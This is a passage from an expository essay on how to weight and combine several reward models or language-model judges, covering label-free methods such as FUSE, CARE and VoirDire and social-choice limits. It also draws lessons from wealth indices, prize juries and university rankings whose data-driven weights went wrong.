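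Lee and colleagues wanted to avoid using labels. They first tried the 2015 method on Weaver's data, using answers to five benchmarks from a large and a small Llama model. The method did worse than a plain average of the judges' scores in 7 of the 10 settings, probably because the judges' errors weren't independent. Many of the reward models' scores were strongly correlated even among only the correct answers or only the incorrect ones.

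Their method, FUSE, is designed to reduce this dependence before it estimates anything. If errors are independent, the joint covariance of three judges divided by the covariance of two of them depends only on the third. The ratio should therefore stay the same when the analyst keeps the third judge and swaps the other two for a different pair. FUSE chooses the cut-offs that turn scores into votes so that this ratio varies as little as possible.

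FUSE then drops judges that appear to be worse than chance and estimates the accuracy of the others. For every trio of judges, it calculates the probability that each answer is right. It averages each answer's probabilities over all the trios, then looks for the weighted combination of the original scores that best fits these averages. It can do all this separately for each question, since a judge may be good at algebra and poor at chemistry.

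The table shows how often each method picked a right answer in four of the settings. Lee and colleagues gave Weaver the labels for 5% of the questions and gave FUSE none.

| Questions | First answer | Plain average of judges | Weaver | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, large Llama model | 42.3% | 57.6% | 64.1% | 64.4% |
| MATH500, small Llama model | 49.9% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 83.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 52.1% | 51.4% | 51.2% | 54.3% |
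| Mathematical Olympiad problems | 53.3% | 63.8% | 62.1% | 63.8% |

FUSE beat the plain average in all ten Llama settings, by about four percentage points on average. It did better than Weaver in five settings and worse in five. On 649 expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam, FUSE was slightly better than taking the first answer, while averaging the judges was slightly worse. On the Olympiad problems, the nine judges were about equally accurate and their errors were nearly independent, so equal weights were close to ideal and FUSE could only match them.

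This is good evidence that agreement can reveal accuracy. But only an answer key showed that the 2015 method fails on these judges and that FUSE works. FUSE's own check can't replace the key, because a steady ratio doesn't prove that the judges are responding to correctness. If every judge voted for long answers and made independent errors, the ratio would be just as steady, and the formula would estimate how well each judge detects length.

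### A shared taste for length or polish

Language-model judges share preferences. In 2024, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite answers to add either emojis and rich formatting or fake references. *VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) measured how much these rewrites changed the combined score of ten judges on a scale from 1 to 10. The last two rows of the table show methods designed to resist such changes.

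| How the scores are combined | Average shift from formatting | Average shift from fake references |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| First principal component | 1.28 | 0.88 |
| CARE | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| VoirDire | 0.30 | 0.23 |

The first principal component was more than twice as sensitive to decoration as the plain average. A preference that many judges share contributes to their agreement, so weighting by agreement can amplify it. Some of the rewrites also rephrased or expanded the answer, so some of the shift may not be bias.

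Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, try to separate taste from quality using only the judges' scores. They assume that several hidden factors influence the judges, one of them quality and the others things like length. CARE splits the dependence among the judges into direct links between particular judges and a few factors that affect many judges at once. The factors are unlabeled, so someone has to decide which one is quality. The simpler version of CARE picks the strongest factor, assuming that quality causes most of the variation the judges share. Zhao and colleagues call this choice "objective" and say it works well when the assumption holds. When it may not hold, they suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the quality factor, or preferring a factor that influences most judges about equally.

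On six datasets of texts with numerical ratings, this version of CARE came closer to the ratings than averaging, majority voting and two other methods. In four of these datasets, CARE found more than one factor. Zhao and colleagues tried each factor as the measure of quality, and the strongest always did best. On Yelp reviews, it predicted the reviewer's star rating with an average error of 0.69 stars, compared with 0.96 for the next best factor. But on three of six datasets where judges classified comments or chose between two answers, this version of CARE did worse than plain averaging. In a simulation where a bias dominated the correlations between judges, its accuracy fell towards chance as the bias grew. Treating the strongest factor as quality therefore works when quality is the strongest thing the judges have in common, and Zhao and colleagues needed human ratings to tell when it was.

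Another experiment with CARE combined ten language models, two human annotators and two simple programs, one of which scored answers by length. CARE correctly separated the length-based program from quality, giving it a link of only 0.10 to the quality factor and 0.74 to a second factor. The small language model Mistral 7B had a link of 0.80 to quality, while each human had a link of 0.34. Yet this dataset defines quality as the average of two human ratings. One person's ratings can be noisy, which would explain a weak link. But ten language models that shared an idea of quality would also outweigh two people who disagreed with them, even if the people were right.

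### Why scores alone can't identify quality

Shin and Sala prove that, in a simple model, no method can tell from scores alone which shared factor is quality. In the model, every judge's score mixes the answer's quality, q, with a nuisance such as its length, c:

x = uq + vc

Here x lists every judge's score for one answer, u lists how strongly each judge responds to quality, and v lists how strongly each responds to length. Both u and v are unit vectors, and they are at right angles to each other. Quality and length are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. There is no noise, and the analyst can have as many answers as they like.

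Now pick any angle θ and define

q′ = q cos θ + c sin θ

c′ = c cos θ − q sin θ

u′ = u cos θ + v sin θ

v′ = v cos θ − u sin θ

u′q′ + v′c′ multiplies out to uq + vc because cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, so every judge's score for every answer is the same as before. The new q′ and c′ are also independent and normally distributed, because a round cloud of points stays round when rotated. The two descriptions fit the scores equally well but identify different directions as quality.

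Suppose judge 1's score measures only quality and judge 2's measures only length. The analyst sees two uncorrelated scores with equal spread. If θ is 45°, quality is instead 0.71 times judge 1's score plus 0.71 times judge 2's. If θ is 90°, quality is judge 2's score. The data would look the same in all three cases.

This rotation argument works only if the two factors are equally strong. CARE assumes they aren't, which lets it find the separate directions. But you still can't tell from the scores which factor is quality and which is length, because a strong length factor and a weak quality factor produce exactly the same scores as a strong quality factor and a weak length factor.

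VoirDire gets the missing information from experiments. Someone edits an answer in a way that should leave its quality unchanged, and the same judges score both versions. The quality part is the same in both, so it cancels:

change in scores = v × (change in c) + noise

Suppose that shortening an answer, without removing any content, lowers three judges' scores by 2, 0 and 1 points. The first and third judges respond to length, and the second doesn't. VoirDire collects such changes from many pairs and shrinks the part of the judges' scores that lies in the directions where the edits moved them most. It then chooses the weights that make this ratio as large as possible:

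(variance of the combined score across answers) / (average squared change under the edits + a penalty on large weights)

In VoirDire, the best combination of judges gives clearly different scores to different answers but nearly the same score to two versions of one answer. A wide spread of scores across answers therefore still counts as a sign of quality, as it does in the first principal component. If the judges share a bias that none of the edits reveals, VoirDire can still reward it.

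Shin and Sala tested VoirDire on 12 datasets with human ratings or labels, using 32 pairs for each type of edit. It came closer to the human answers than averaging, CARE and the other methods on 11 of them. CARE did slightly better on the twelfth, a dataset of toxic comments. On Yelp reviews, VoirDire's average error was 0.51 stars, compared with 0.69 for CARE. Across the six datasets with numerical ratings, VoirDire's error was on average 7.4% lower than that of the best other method for each dataset. On the other six, its accuracy was 2.2 percentage points higher.

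### Who decides which edits should not matter

Writing the edits requires no labels, but Shin and Sala used human labels to choose among them. AI assistants looked at examples from each dataset and proposed changes that should be irrelevant, yielding 12 to 53 usable types of edit per dataset. Shin and Sala then searched for the combination that best matched the human answers on 10–15% of the data, and kept two to six types. For Yelp, they kept four of 30, which shortened the review, turned lists into prose, added quotation marks in the margin or wrapped the text in tags. Some of VoirDire's lead over plain averaging may come from this search, since averaging uses no labels. CARE also used labels, but only to tune its settings.

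Ignoring tags around a restaurant review is uncontroversial. It is more debatable whether judges should ignore other candidate edits, such as adding hedges or making the text more informal. If a diagnosis is uncertain, a hedge makes a medical answer more honest, and a judge should reward it. Informality changes the tone, which judges comparing chatbot answers were instructed to consider. Length doesn't affect whether a proof is correct, but it matters for a flood warning sent by text.

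Even the right response to fake references is debatable. CARE and VoirDire both treat a smaller change in the score as better when someone adds a fake reference to an answer. That is right if the only question is whether the rest of the answer is true, but a developer who cares about honesty would want the score to fall.

Shin and Sala's software automatically rejects a rewrite that changes a number, changes the number of negations or replaces too many words, but it can't determine whether the remaining differences matter. Shin and Sala concede that it is hard to guarantee that an edit preserves what the judges are supposed to measure. Someone has to decide which differences matter, because the proof shows that the scores contain no information about which factor ought to count.

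### Estimating a fact and trading off goods

When the aim is to find out whether a proof is correct, the weights are estimates of the judges' accuracy, and an answer key can show whether those estimates are wrong. Two developers who disagree about how much safety matters have no reason to disagree about which judge is better at spotting faulty proofs. There is a good case that weights like these contain no value judgments, because using them doesn't require trading one good for another.

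The same calculation fails when the rewards measure different goods. In the four-answer example, helpfulness and correctness rise and fall together, while safety tends to move the opposite way. For standardised scores, the three-judge formula should give each reward's correlation with the hidden truth. Here it gives 0.96 for helpfulness, 1.02 for correctness and −0.80 for safety. A correlation can't exceed 1, so the formula's assumptions don't fit these scores.

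The minus sign would do more harm. The formula doesn't determine whether the safety model is the unreliable judge or the other two are, but if we assume that most judges beat chance, it must be the safety model. FUSE drops judges that appear to be worse than chance, so a developer who applied its rule here would discard the safety model, even though it made no mistake and measured something that the other two don't.

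If the hidden truth is how good each answer is overall, as a supporter could argue, and every reward is a noisy estimate of it, then the errors are far from independent, because any two helpfulness models leave out safety. If a developer uses two copies of one helpfulness model and a safety model that has a correlation of 0.2 with each, the formula returns reliabilities of 1, 1 and 0.2. The helpfulness model would seem to measure overall quality perfectly just because the developer had included it twice.

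Data on people's overall preferences are a mixed case. In one of VoirDire's tests, judges had to predict which of two chatbot answers a person had preferred, and the combined score was right 64.6% of the time. Which answer the person chose is a fact, so weights can estimate it well or badly. But the choice reflects that person's preferences, and the trade-offs between accuracy, safety and tone come from the people who voted. Weights fitted to their choices are therefore closer to elicited weights than to weights computed from scores alone.

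A developer with several reward models for each quality can use agreement to help decide which safety models to trust, and let people decide how much the resulting safety score should count against helpfulness. This works only to the extent that safety has a single right answer for the models to agree on. In the dataset of toxic comments that both CARE and VoirDire used, a comment counts as toxic if at least half the annotators called it toxic. A comment that 45% of them found toxic therefore counts as harmless, and a judge that labels it toxic is scored as wrong.

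## How the comparison set changes the ranking, and cases that went wrong

Data-driven weights depend on which answers are in the comparison set, so whoever chooses the set influences the weights, often without meaning to.

### One hopeless answer

Suppose the developer adds to the four-answer example an answer E that scores 0.3 for helpfulness, 0.3 for correctness and 0.20 for safety. E is worse than A, B and C on every reward, so it can't rank first under any positive weights. But adding it changes CRITIC's winner from B to A.

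Adding E hardly changes CRITIC's weights, which go from 0.25, 0.28 and 0.47 to 0.26, 0.26 and 0.48. But E widens the range of the safety scores from 0.10 to 0.70, so B's rescaled safety lead over A shrinks from 0.40 to 0.06. A's leads in helpfulness and correctness stay the same, and A now wins 0.93 to 0.84.

Adding a different bad answer has the opposite effect. Let F be a blank reply that scores 0 for helpfulness and correctness and 0.80 for safety. It is no better than any of the original four on any reward. If the developer adds F instead of E, the ranges of helpfulness and correctness widen, and C wins with 0.73, ahead of B with 0.61 and A with 0.49.

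| Comparison set | Helpfulness weight | Correctness weight | Safety weight | Helpfulness that one point of safety makes up for | CRITIC's winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 13 points | B |
| A, B, C, D, E | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 1.8 points | A |
| A, B, C, D, F | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 18 points | C |

Any of the three serious candidates, A, B and C, can win depending on which hopeless answer is in the set, even though their own scores are the same in every row.

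E also changes the exchange rates under the other rules:

| Rule | Helpfulness that one point of safety makes up for, without E | With E |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, original scores | 0.13 | 1.0 |
| Entropy, original scores | 0.007 | 0.64 |
| Equal variance | 7.5 | 1.0 |
| First principal component | −7.0 | 0.57 |

A wins under all four of these rules with or without E, although adding E increases its lead over B from 0.03 to 1.0 under equal variance. The first principal component changes most. E is bad at everything and nobody would choose it, but adding it makes all the correlations positive and moves safety's weight from −0.55 to +0.37, so a higher safety score raises the combined score instead of lowering it.

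The rules also agree more closely once E is included, because E's safety score happens to give safety almost exactly the same spread as helpfulness. That coincidence is not a sign that a broader comparison set gives better weights.

### Why other answers have to matter

This dependence is not a quirk of these formulas. Arrow's theorem, which Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951, covers only methods that combine rankings. In 1970 Amartya Sen extended the result to utilities, which are numbers for how good each option is for each person, in cases where everyone's utilities have their own arbitrary unit and zero. The same proof applies to rewards if each reward takes the place of a person. The conditions are:

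1. The rule produces a consistent ranking whatever the scores are.
2. If every reward scores one answer above another, so does the final ranking.
3. No single reward decides every comparison on which it has a preference.
4. The ranking of two answers depends only on the scores of those two answers. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
5. Changing the unit or the zero of any one reward leaves the ranking as it was.

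With three or more answers, no rule can meet all five.

To see why, we can compare A and B. By the fourth condition, the rule can use only their own scores, which are 0.9 and 0.7 for helpfulness, 0.9 and 0.8 for correctness, and 0.80 and 0.84 for safety. By the fifth, we can subtract 0.7 from every helpfulness score and divide by 0.2, which gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0. Rescaling the other two rewards in the same way gives A 1 and B 0 for correctness, and A 0 and B 1 for safety. Any other pair in which the first answer leads on helpfulness and correctness and trails on safety reduces to the same numbers, whatever the size of the gaps. The rule can therefore use only which answer each reward scores higher, and Arrow's theorem covers such rules.

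A related result covers methods that both take in and produce utilities. The economist Paul Samuelson had conjectured that Arrow's theorem would still hold for these methods. Schmeidler and Kalai (1977), in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences*, proved that it does, but only if the method is also required to be continuous, meaning roughly that small changes in the inputs can't make the output jump.

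Each way of setting weights must violate at least one of Sen's conditions. Elicited weights in a plain weighted sum violate the fifth, because they depend on the rewards' units. This does little harm, since a developer who changes a unit can convert the weight to match. Equal variance and CRITIC meet the fifth condition by measuring each reward against the other answers' scores, which violates the fourth. The first principal component also violates the fourth, and it can violate the second when a weight is negative. Entropy and standard-deviation weights on the original scores violate both the fourth and the fifth.

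If no person supplies the exchange rate and the units are arbitrary, the rate has to come from the other answers in the set.

### Is independence worth keeping?

Some economists would give up the fourth condition. Pearce (2021), in *Individual and Social Welfare*, argues that Arrow should never have imposed it on ethical methods of combining preferences, and attributes the mistake to logical positivism's influence on economics. This view is reasonable in the example, because E's safety score of 0.20 is evidence that the gap of 0.04 between A and B is small compared with what can go wrong. Someone who had seen only the original four answers might have thought the gap was large.

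This is a good argument for a comparison set that represents the real range of outcomes, but the developer still has to decide which outcomes belong in it and how often each should appear. E makes the safety gap look minor, while F makes the gaps in helpfulness and correctness look minor. The scores don't determine which is the better guide.

Another solution is to multiply the scores instead of adding them. *A different approach to university rankings* proposes this, noting that rankings based on sums can put universities in a different order when other institutions join or leave the list. For the four answers, the developer would raise each score to a power, which acts as its weight, and multiply the results. With all the powers at 1, A scores 0.648 and B scores 0.470. Changing a reward's unit multiplies both products by the same number, so it can't affect the order, and E has no effect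 either.

Multiplying scores requires a true zero, though, which a count of publications has but a Bradley–Terry reward lacks. Adding a constant to every safety score would change the ratios between the products. Someone also has to set the powers, which determine what percentage gain in safety offsets a 1% loss of helpfulness. If a formula computes the powers from the comparison set, the ranking of two answers can again depend on the other answers in the set.

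### Weights that move during training

An analyst who ranks power plants chooses the comparison set once. In GRPO and its variants, the language model writes a new set for every prompt, so the set changes as the model learns.

Suppose the model writes answers like A to E early in training and later stops writing answers like E. Under equal variance, one point of safety makes up for 1.0 point of helpfulness at first and 7.5 points later. Under standard-deviation weights on the original scores, it also starts at 1.0 but falls to 0.13. Once the serious failures have gone, equal variance is therefore much stricter about safety than before, while standard-deviation weights are much more lenient. A developer could defend either policy, although the stricter one gives up a lot of helpfulness for the difference between safety scores of 0.80 and 0.84, and the more lenient one weakens the pressure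 that removed answers like E. With data-driven weights, the policy changes without anyone deciding that it should.

The lenient method could also cause a cycle. If the model starts writing unsafe answers again, the safety scores spread out and the safety weight goes back up.

Chance also affects the exchange rate. If 2% of the model's answers resemble E, a group of 16 answers has a 28% chance of containing at least one, and a group of 64 has a 73% chance. The rate will therefore differ between prompts just because an unsafe answer turned up in one group and not in another. Developers choose the group size for reasons such as the computing power required, but it also affects how often safety gets a low rate. So does the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how varied the model's answers are.

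People who publish indices every year face the same problem. Paruolo and colleagues warn that standardising makes editions of an index harder to compare if the means and variances change between them. A country's score can then fall even though nothing in the country has changed. Fixing the scale in advance solves this, both for indices and in training, where developers can take each reward's spread from a reference set of answers. But under equal variance, the rate is fixed at 1.0 if the reference set includes E and at 7.5 if it doesn't, so choosing the reference set amounts to choosing the weights.

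### Wealth indices that counted cattle as poverty

Researchers outside AI have used data-driven weights long enough to learn how they go wrong. One of the best-documented cases is the "wealth index" in the Demographic and Health Surveys, which cover households in developing countries. Many of these households have no reliable record of income, so survey staff ask what they own and combine the answers into an index, using the first principal component for the weights. Researchers use the index to separate rich households from poor ones.

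*Measuring Inequality by Asset Indices* (Wittenberg and Leibbrandt, 2017) examined the weights for South Africa's 1998 survey of about 12,000 households. The published index gave livestock negative weights. The right-hand column of the table shows an alternative index, explained below. Weights are comparable only within a column.

| Asset | Share of people whose household has it | Weight in the published index | Weight in the alternative index |
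|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 80% | 0.097 | 0.05 |
| Television | 58% | 0.165 | 0.10 |
| Refrigerator | 51% | 0.184 | 0.14 |
| Car | 25% | 0.172 | 0.49 |
| Sheep or cattle | 10% | −0.115 | 0.29 |
| Donkey or horse | 2% | −0.089 | 2.84 |
| Motorcycle | 2% | 0.166 | 52.57 |

A family with cattle and a radio scored lower than an otherwise identical family with neither, because the index subtracted more for the cattle than it added for the radio. Wittenberg and Leibbrandt found that the people the index ranked poorest invariably owned livestock. Among people with more than the minimum of one room, 13% scored below the average for people with no movable possessions.

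The negative weights arose because livestock is mostly rural, whereas televisions and refrigerators need electricity, which is more common in towns. Households that owned cattle therefore tended not to own the other items, so the first principal component measured a mixture of wealth and urban living.

The method can fail even with two assets. In an example from the paper, 70% of people own the first asset, 40% own the second and 20% own both. If ownership of the two were unrelated, 28% would own both, so the correlation is negative.

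| What the person owns | Share of people | Score on the first principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Only the more common asset | 50% | −1.04 |
| Both assets | 20% | 0.40 |
| Neither | 10% | 0.50 |
| Only the rarer asset | 20% | 1.95 |

Someone with neither asset ranks above someone with both. Two popular alternatives, factor analysis and multiple correspondence analysis, rank the four groups in the same order.

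In the South African data, the error affected who counted as poor. With the poor defined as the bottom 40% on the index, the published version classified 72% of people in the countryside and 10% of those in large cities as poor. With the alternative weights, recalculated without motorcycles, the figures were 60% and 20%. Wittenberg and Leibbrandt list surveys from 14 other African countries in which rural assets such as land and cattle also had negative weights.

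Earlier researchers had checked such indices against income and spending and been broadly satisfied. Wittenberg and Leibbrandt found the fault by applying a different test, that owning more of something good should never lower a household's rank. To apply it, they had to know that cattle are good to own. A negative weight is sometimes correct, because some survey items record poor living conditions and should count against a household. The correlations look the same whether an item is a valuable asset that townspeople lack or a hardship they escape.

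Wittenberg and Leibbrandt's alternative follows a method that Banerjee proposed in 2010. It divides each asset by its average and measures variation from zero instead of from the mean, which rules out negative weights. But dividing by the average inflates the weight of anything rare. In the first version, a motorcycle counted as much as 107 cars. They judged that this was unlikely to reflect a motorcycle's real worth, and removed motorcycles from the index. A personal computer then counted as much as 12 cars, which they considered less outlandish and kept.

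### A poster prize and three zeros

Entropy and CRITIC weights can also conflict with priorities people have already stated. In *Impact of the Objective Attribute Weighting on Five Popular Multi-Criteria Decision-Making Methods*, Merkepçi (2024) used data from a 2004 prize for the best poster at a scientific conference. Five jurors scored 13 posters, and the stated weights were 0.4 for scientific quality, 0.3 for contribution to the field, 0.2 for originality and 0.1 for presentation.

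Merkepçi multiplied the scores by these weights, computed new weights from the results, and expected them to follow the same order of importance. CRITIC gave presentation the highest weight for all five jurors, between 0.29 and 0.44. Entropy weighting gave it 0.46 for the third juror, twice the weight of scientific quality. Only standard-deviation weighting kept the stated order, and it did so for four of the five jurors.

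This was partly a fault in the test. Multiplying scores by 0.4 instead of 0.1 is a change of unit that makes their spread four times as large, so standard-deviation weighting gives those scores more weight. The multiplication cancels out of the shares used in entropy weighting. It also cancels out of CRITIC if the analyst rescales the scores first, as analysts usually do. These two rules therefore could not reflect the stated priorities, even though someone had written them into the table.

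Entropy weights are sensitive to zeros. The fifth juror gave three posters 0 for their contribution to the field, and entropy weighting gave that criterion half of the total weight. If the juror had given those posters 1 instead, the criterion's weight would have been about 0.37.

Merkepçi also questions whether spread measures how well a criterion helps people tell options apart, as its supporters say it does. A buyer might see five houses listed at $900,000, $700,000, $500,000, $300,000 and $100,000, or five listed at $900,000, $905,000, $500,000, $110,000 and $100,000. Merkepçi argues that price is more helpful in the first list, where it separates all five houses, than in the second, where it separates only three groups. But both entropy and standard-deviation weights give price more weight in the second list, because more of the prices are at the extremes. The rules therefore fail by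 their supporters' own standard, although noticing this required a judgment about what helps a buyer.

### University rankings and development indices

People who choose weights by hand can also get results they didn't intend. Paruolo and colleagues compared the stated weights in six well-known indices with each component's actual influence. They measured influence by how much the variance of the index would fall, on average, if that component were held fixed.

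In the 2008 university ranking from the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, employers' opinions had a stated weight of 10% but accounted for 24% of the influence. The ratio of teachers to students, meant to represent teaching, had a stated weight of 20% but only 9% of the influence. In the 2009 Human Development Index, school enrolment had a third of the weight of income, but holding either constant would have lowered the index's variance by more than 80%. The index's four components were all strongly correlated, and Paruolo and colleagues call its weights "little more than cosmetic".

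The largest gap between weight and influence was in the Sustainable Society Index, which gave equal weight to "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world". Holding the first constant would have removed about two thirds of the variance in the index, while holding the second constant would have removed only about a tenth. Some of the index's components conflict, with correlations as low as −0.62. Equal influence would have required weights of 0.16 for the first component and 0.41 for the second.

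Supporters of data-driven weights can fairly cite these cases against their critics, because people set these weights and still didn't get the influence they seemed to want. But the weights weren't necessarily wrong. Weights in a weighted sum set exchange rates, and these set them exactly as stated. The mismatch between weight and influence is a fault only if the designers meant the weights to describe influence. Paruolo and colleagues note that designers often present weights that way. They also suggest that the designers of the 2009 Human Development Index might have wanted roughly equal influence, in which case the unequal weights achieved it. The designers didn't document which they intended, and more data on countries couldn't settle the question.

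Paruolo and colleagues report that the weights in an index of product market regulation first came from principal component analysis, a data-driven method, and later from a simpler, more transparent one. They say weights from principal component analysis are hard to interpret and communicate because they maximise variance and don't reflect what the index is supposed to value.

### Are these cases misuses?

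Defenders of the formulas can reply that these bad results come from misuse, since analysts shouldn't apply principal component analysis to a mixture of urban and rural assets without checking the signs, use entropy weighting on scores with many zeros, or leave hopeless options in the comparison set. Some of the critics partly agree. Wittenberg and Leibbrandt still think asset indices are useful, and object mainly to producing them in "semi-automated ways" without looking at the weights. Merkepçi advises analysts to compare the order of importance under each rule with the order they have in mind, and to pick the rule that matches best.

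Merkepçi's advice is sensible, but an analyst who follows it is using the formula to reproduce priorities they already have, and so can no longer claim that the weights are preference-free. The livestock error occurred in mainstream practice. The surveys published the index with their data, and by April 2014 the paper that popularised the method had more than 2,400 citations.

Some of the checks need much less judgment than others. To notice that cattle shouldn't count against a household, an analyst only has to know that cattle are good to own, not how much a cow is worth relative to a radio. The same is true of the format reward that whitening turned into a penalty. Banning negative weights for anything a person has marked as good would prevent both errors, and a defender of data-driven weights could reasonably say that the ban contains only a minimal value judgment that almost everyone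 shares.

However, the motorcycle would pass this check, because its weight was positive and owning one correctly raised a household's rank. The weight was the wrong size, and recognising that requires at least a rough idea of what a motorcycle is worth compared with a car. CRITIC also passes the check, because all its weights are positive whether the set includes E, F or neither. But one point of safety makes up for 1.8 points of helpfulness with E, 18 with F and 13 with neither.

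### When the choice of rule hardly matters

In many published comparisons, different rules lead to nearly the same ranking. Merkepçi combined the three sets of weights for the posters with five ranking methods. One poster came first in 14 of the 15 combinations, and another came last in all 15. In the South African data, indices based on principal components, factor analysis and multiple correspondence analysis had correlations above 0.99 with one another. The 2010 version of the Human Development Index gave its three components nearly equal influence, and Paruolo and colleagues found that adding the components instead of multiplying them would not have changed this.

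One reason for such agreement is that some options are better on almost everything. *Are MCDA Methods Benchmarkable?* gives an example in which one criterion has a weight of 0.33 under equal weights, 0.44 under standard-deviation weights and 0.68 under entropy weighting. TOPSIS, a popular ranking method, puts the same option first under all three weightings. That option has the best score on all three criteria, so any positive weights should favour it. The other options involve trade-offs, and one drops from second under equal weights to fourth under entropy weighting. The winning poster was similarly at or near the top on most criteria for most jurors.

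Different weighting rules are also likely to produce similar rankings when the components are strongly correlated, as in the 2009 Human Development Index. If countries with high life expectancy also have high incomes and good schools, changing the weights moves few countries very far. An analyst can then use whichever rule is most convenient.

But a high overall correlation can hide large changes for a minority. When Wittenberg and Leibbrandt removed livestock from the principal-component index, the new index had a correlation of 0.997 with the old one. Only about a tenth of the population owns livestock, so treating these households quite differently barely affects the correlation. Their alternative index had a correlation of 0.76 with the version without livestock. In a comparison with this alternative, 175 households were in the poorest fifth on one index and the richest fifth on the other.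 All of them owned a horse or donkey, and about three quarters also owned sheep or cattle.

To find out whether the choice of rule matters, a developer should look at the answers on which the rewards conflict. If almost every helpful answer is also safe, the rules may agree on nearly all of them. They will differ on the few prompts where a more helpful answer is less safe, which are the prompts where the developer needed an exchange rate between helpfulness and safety.
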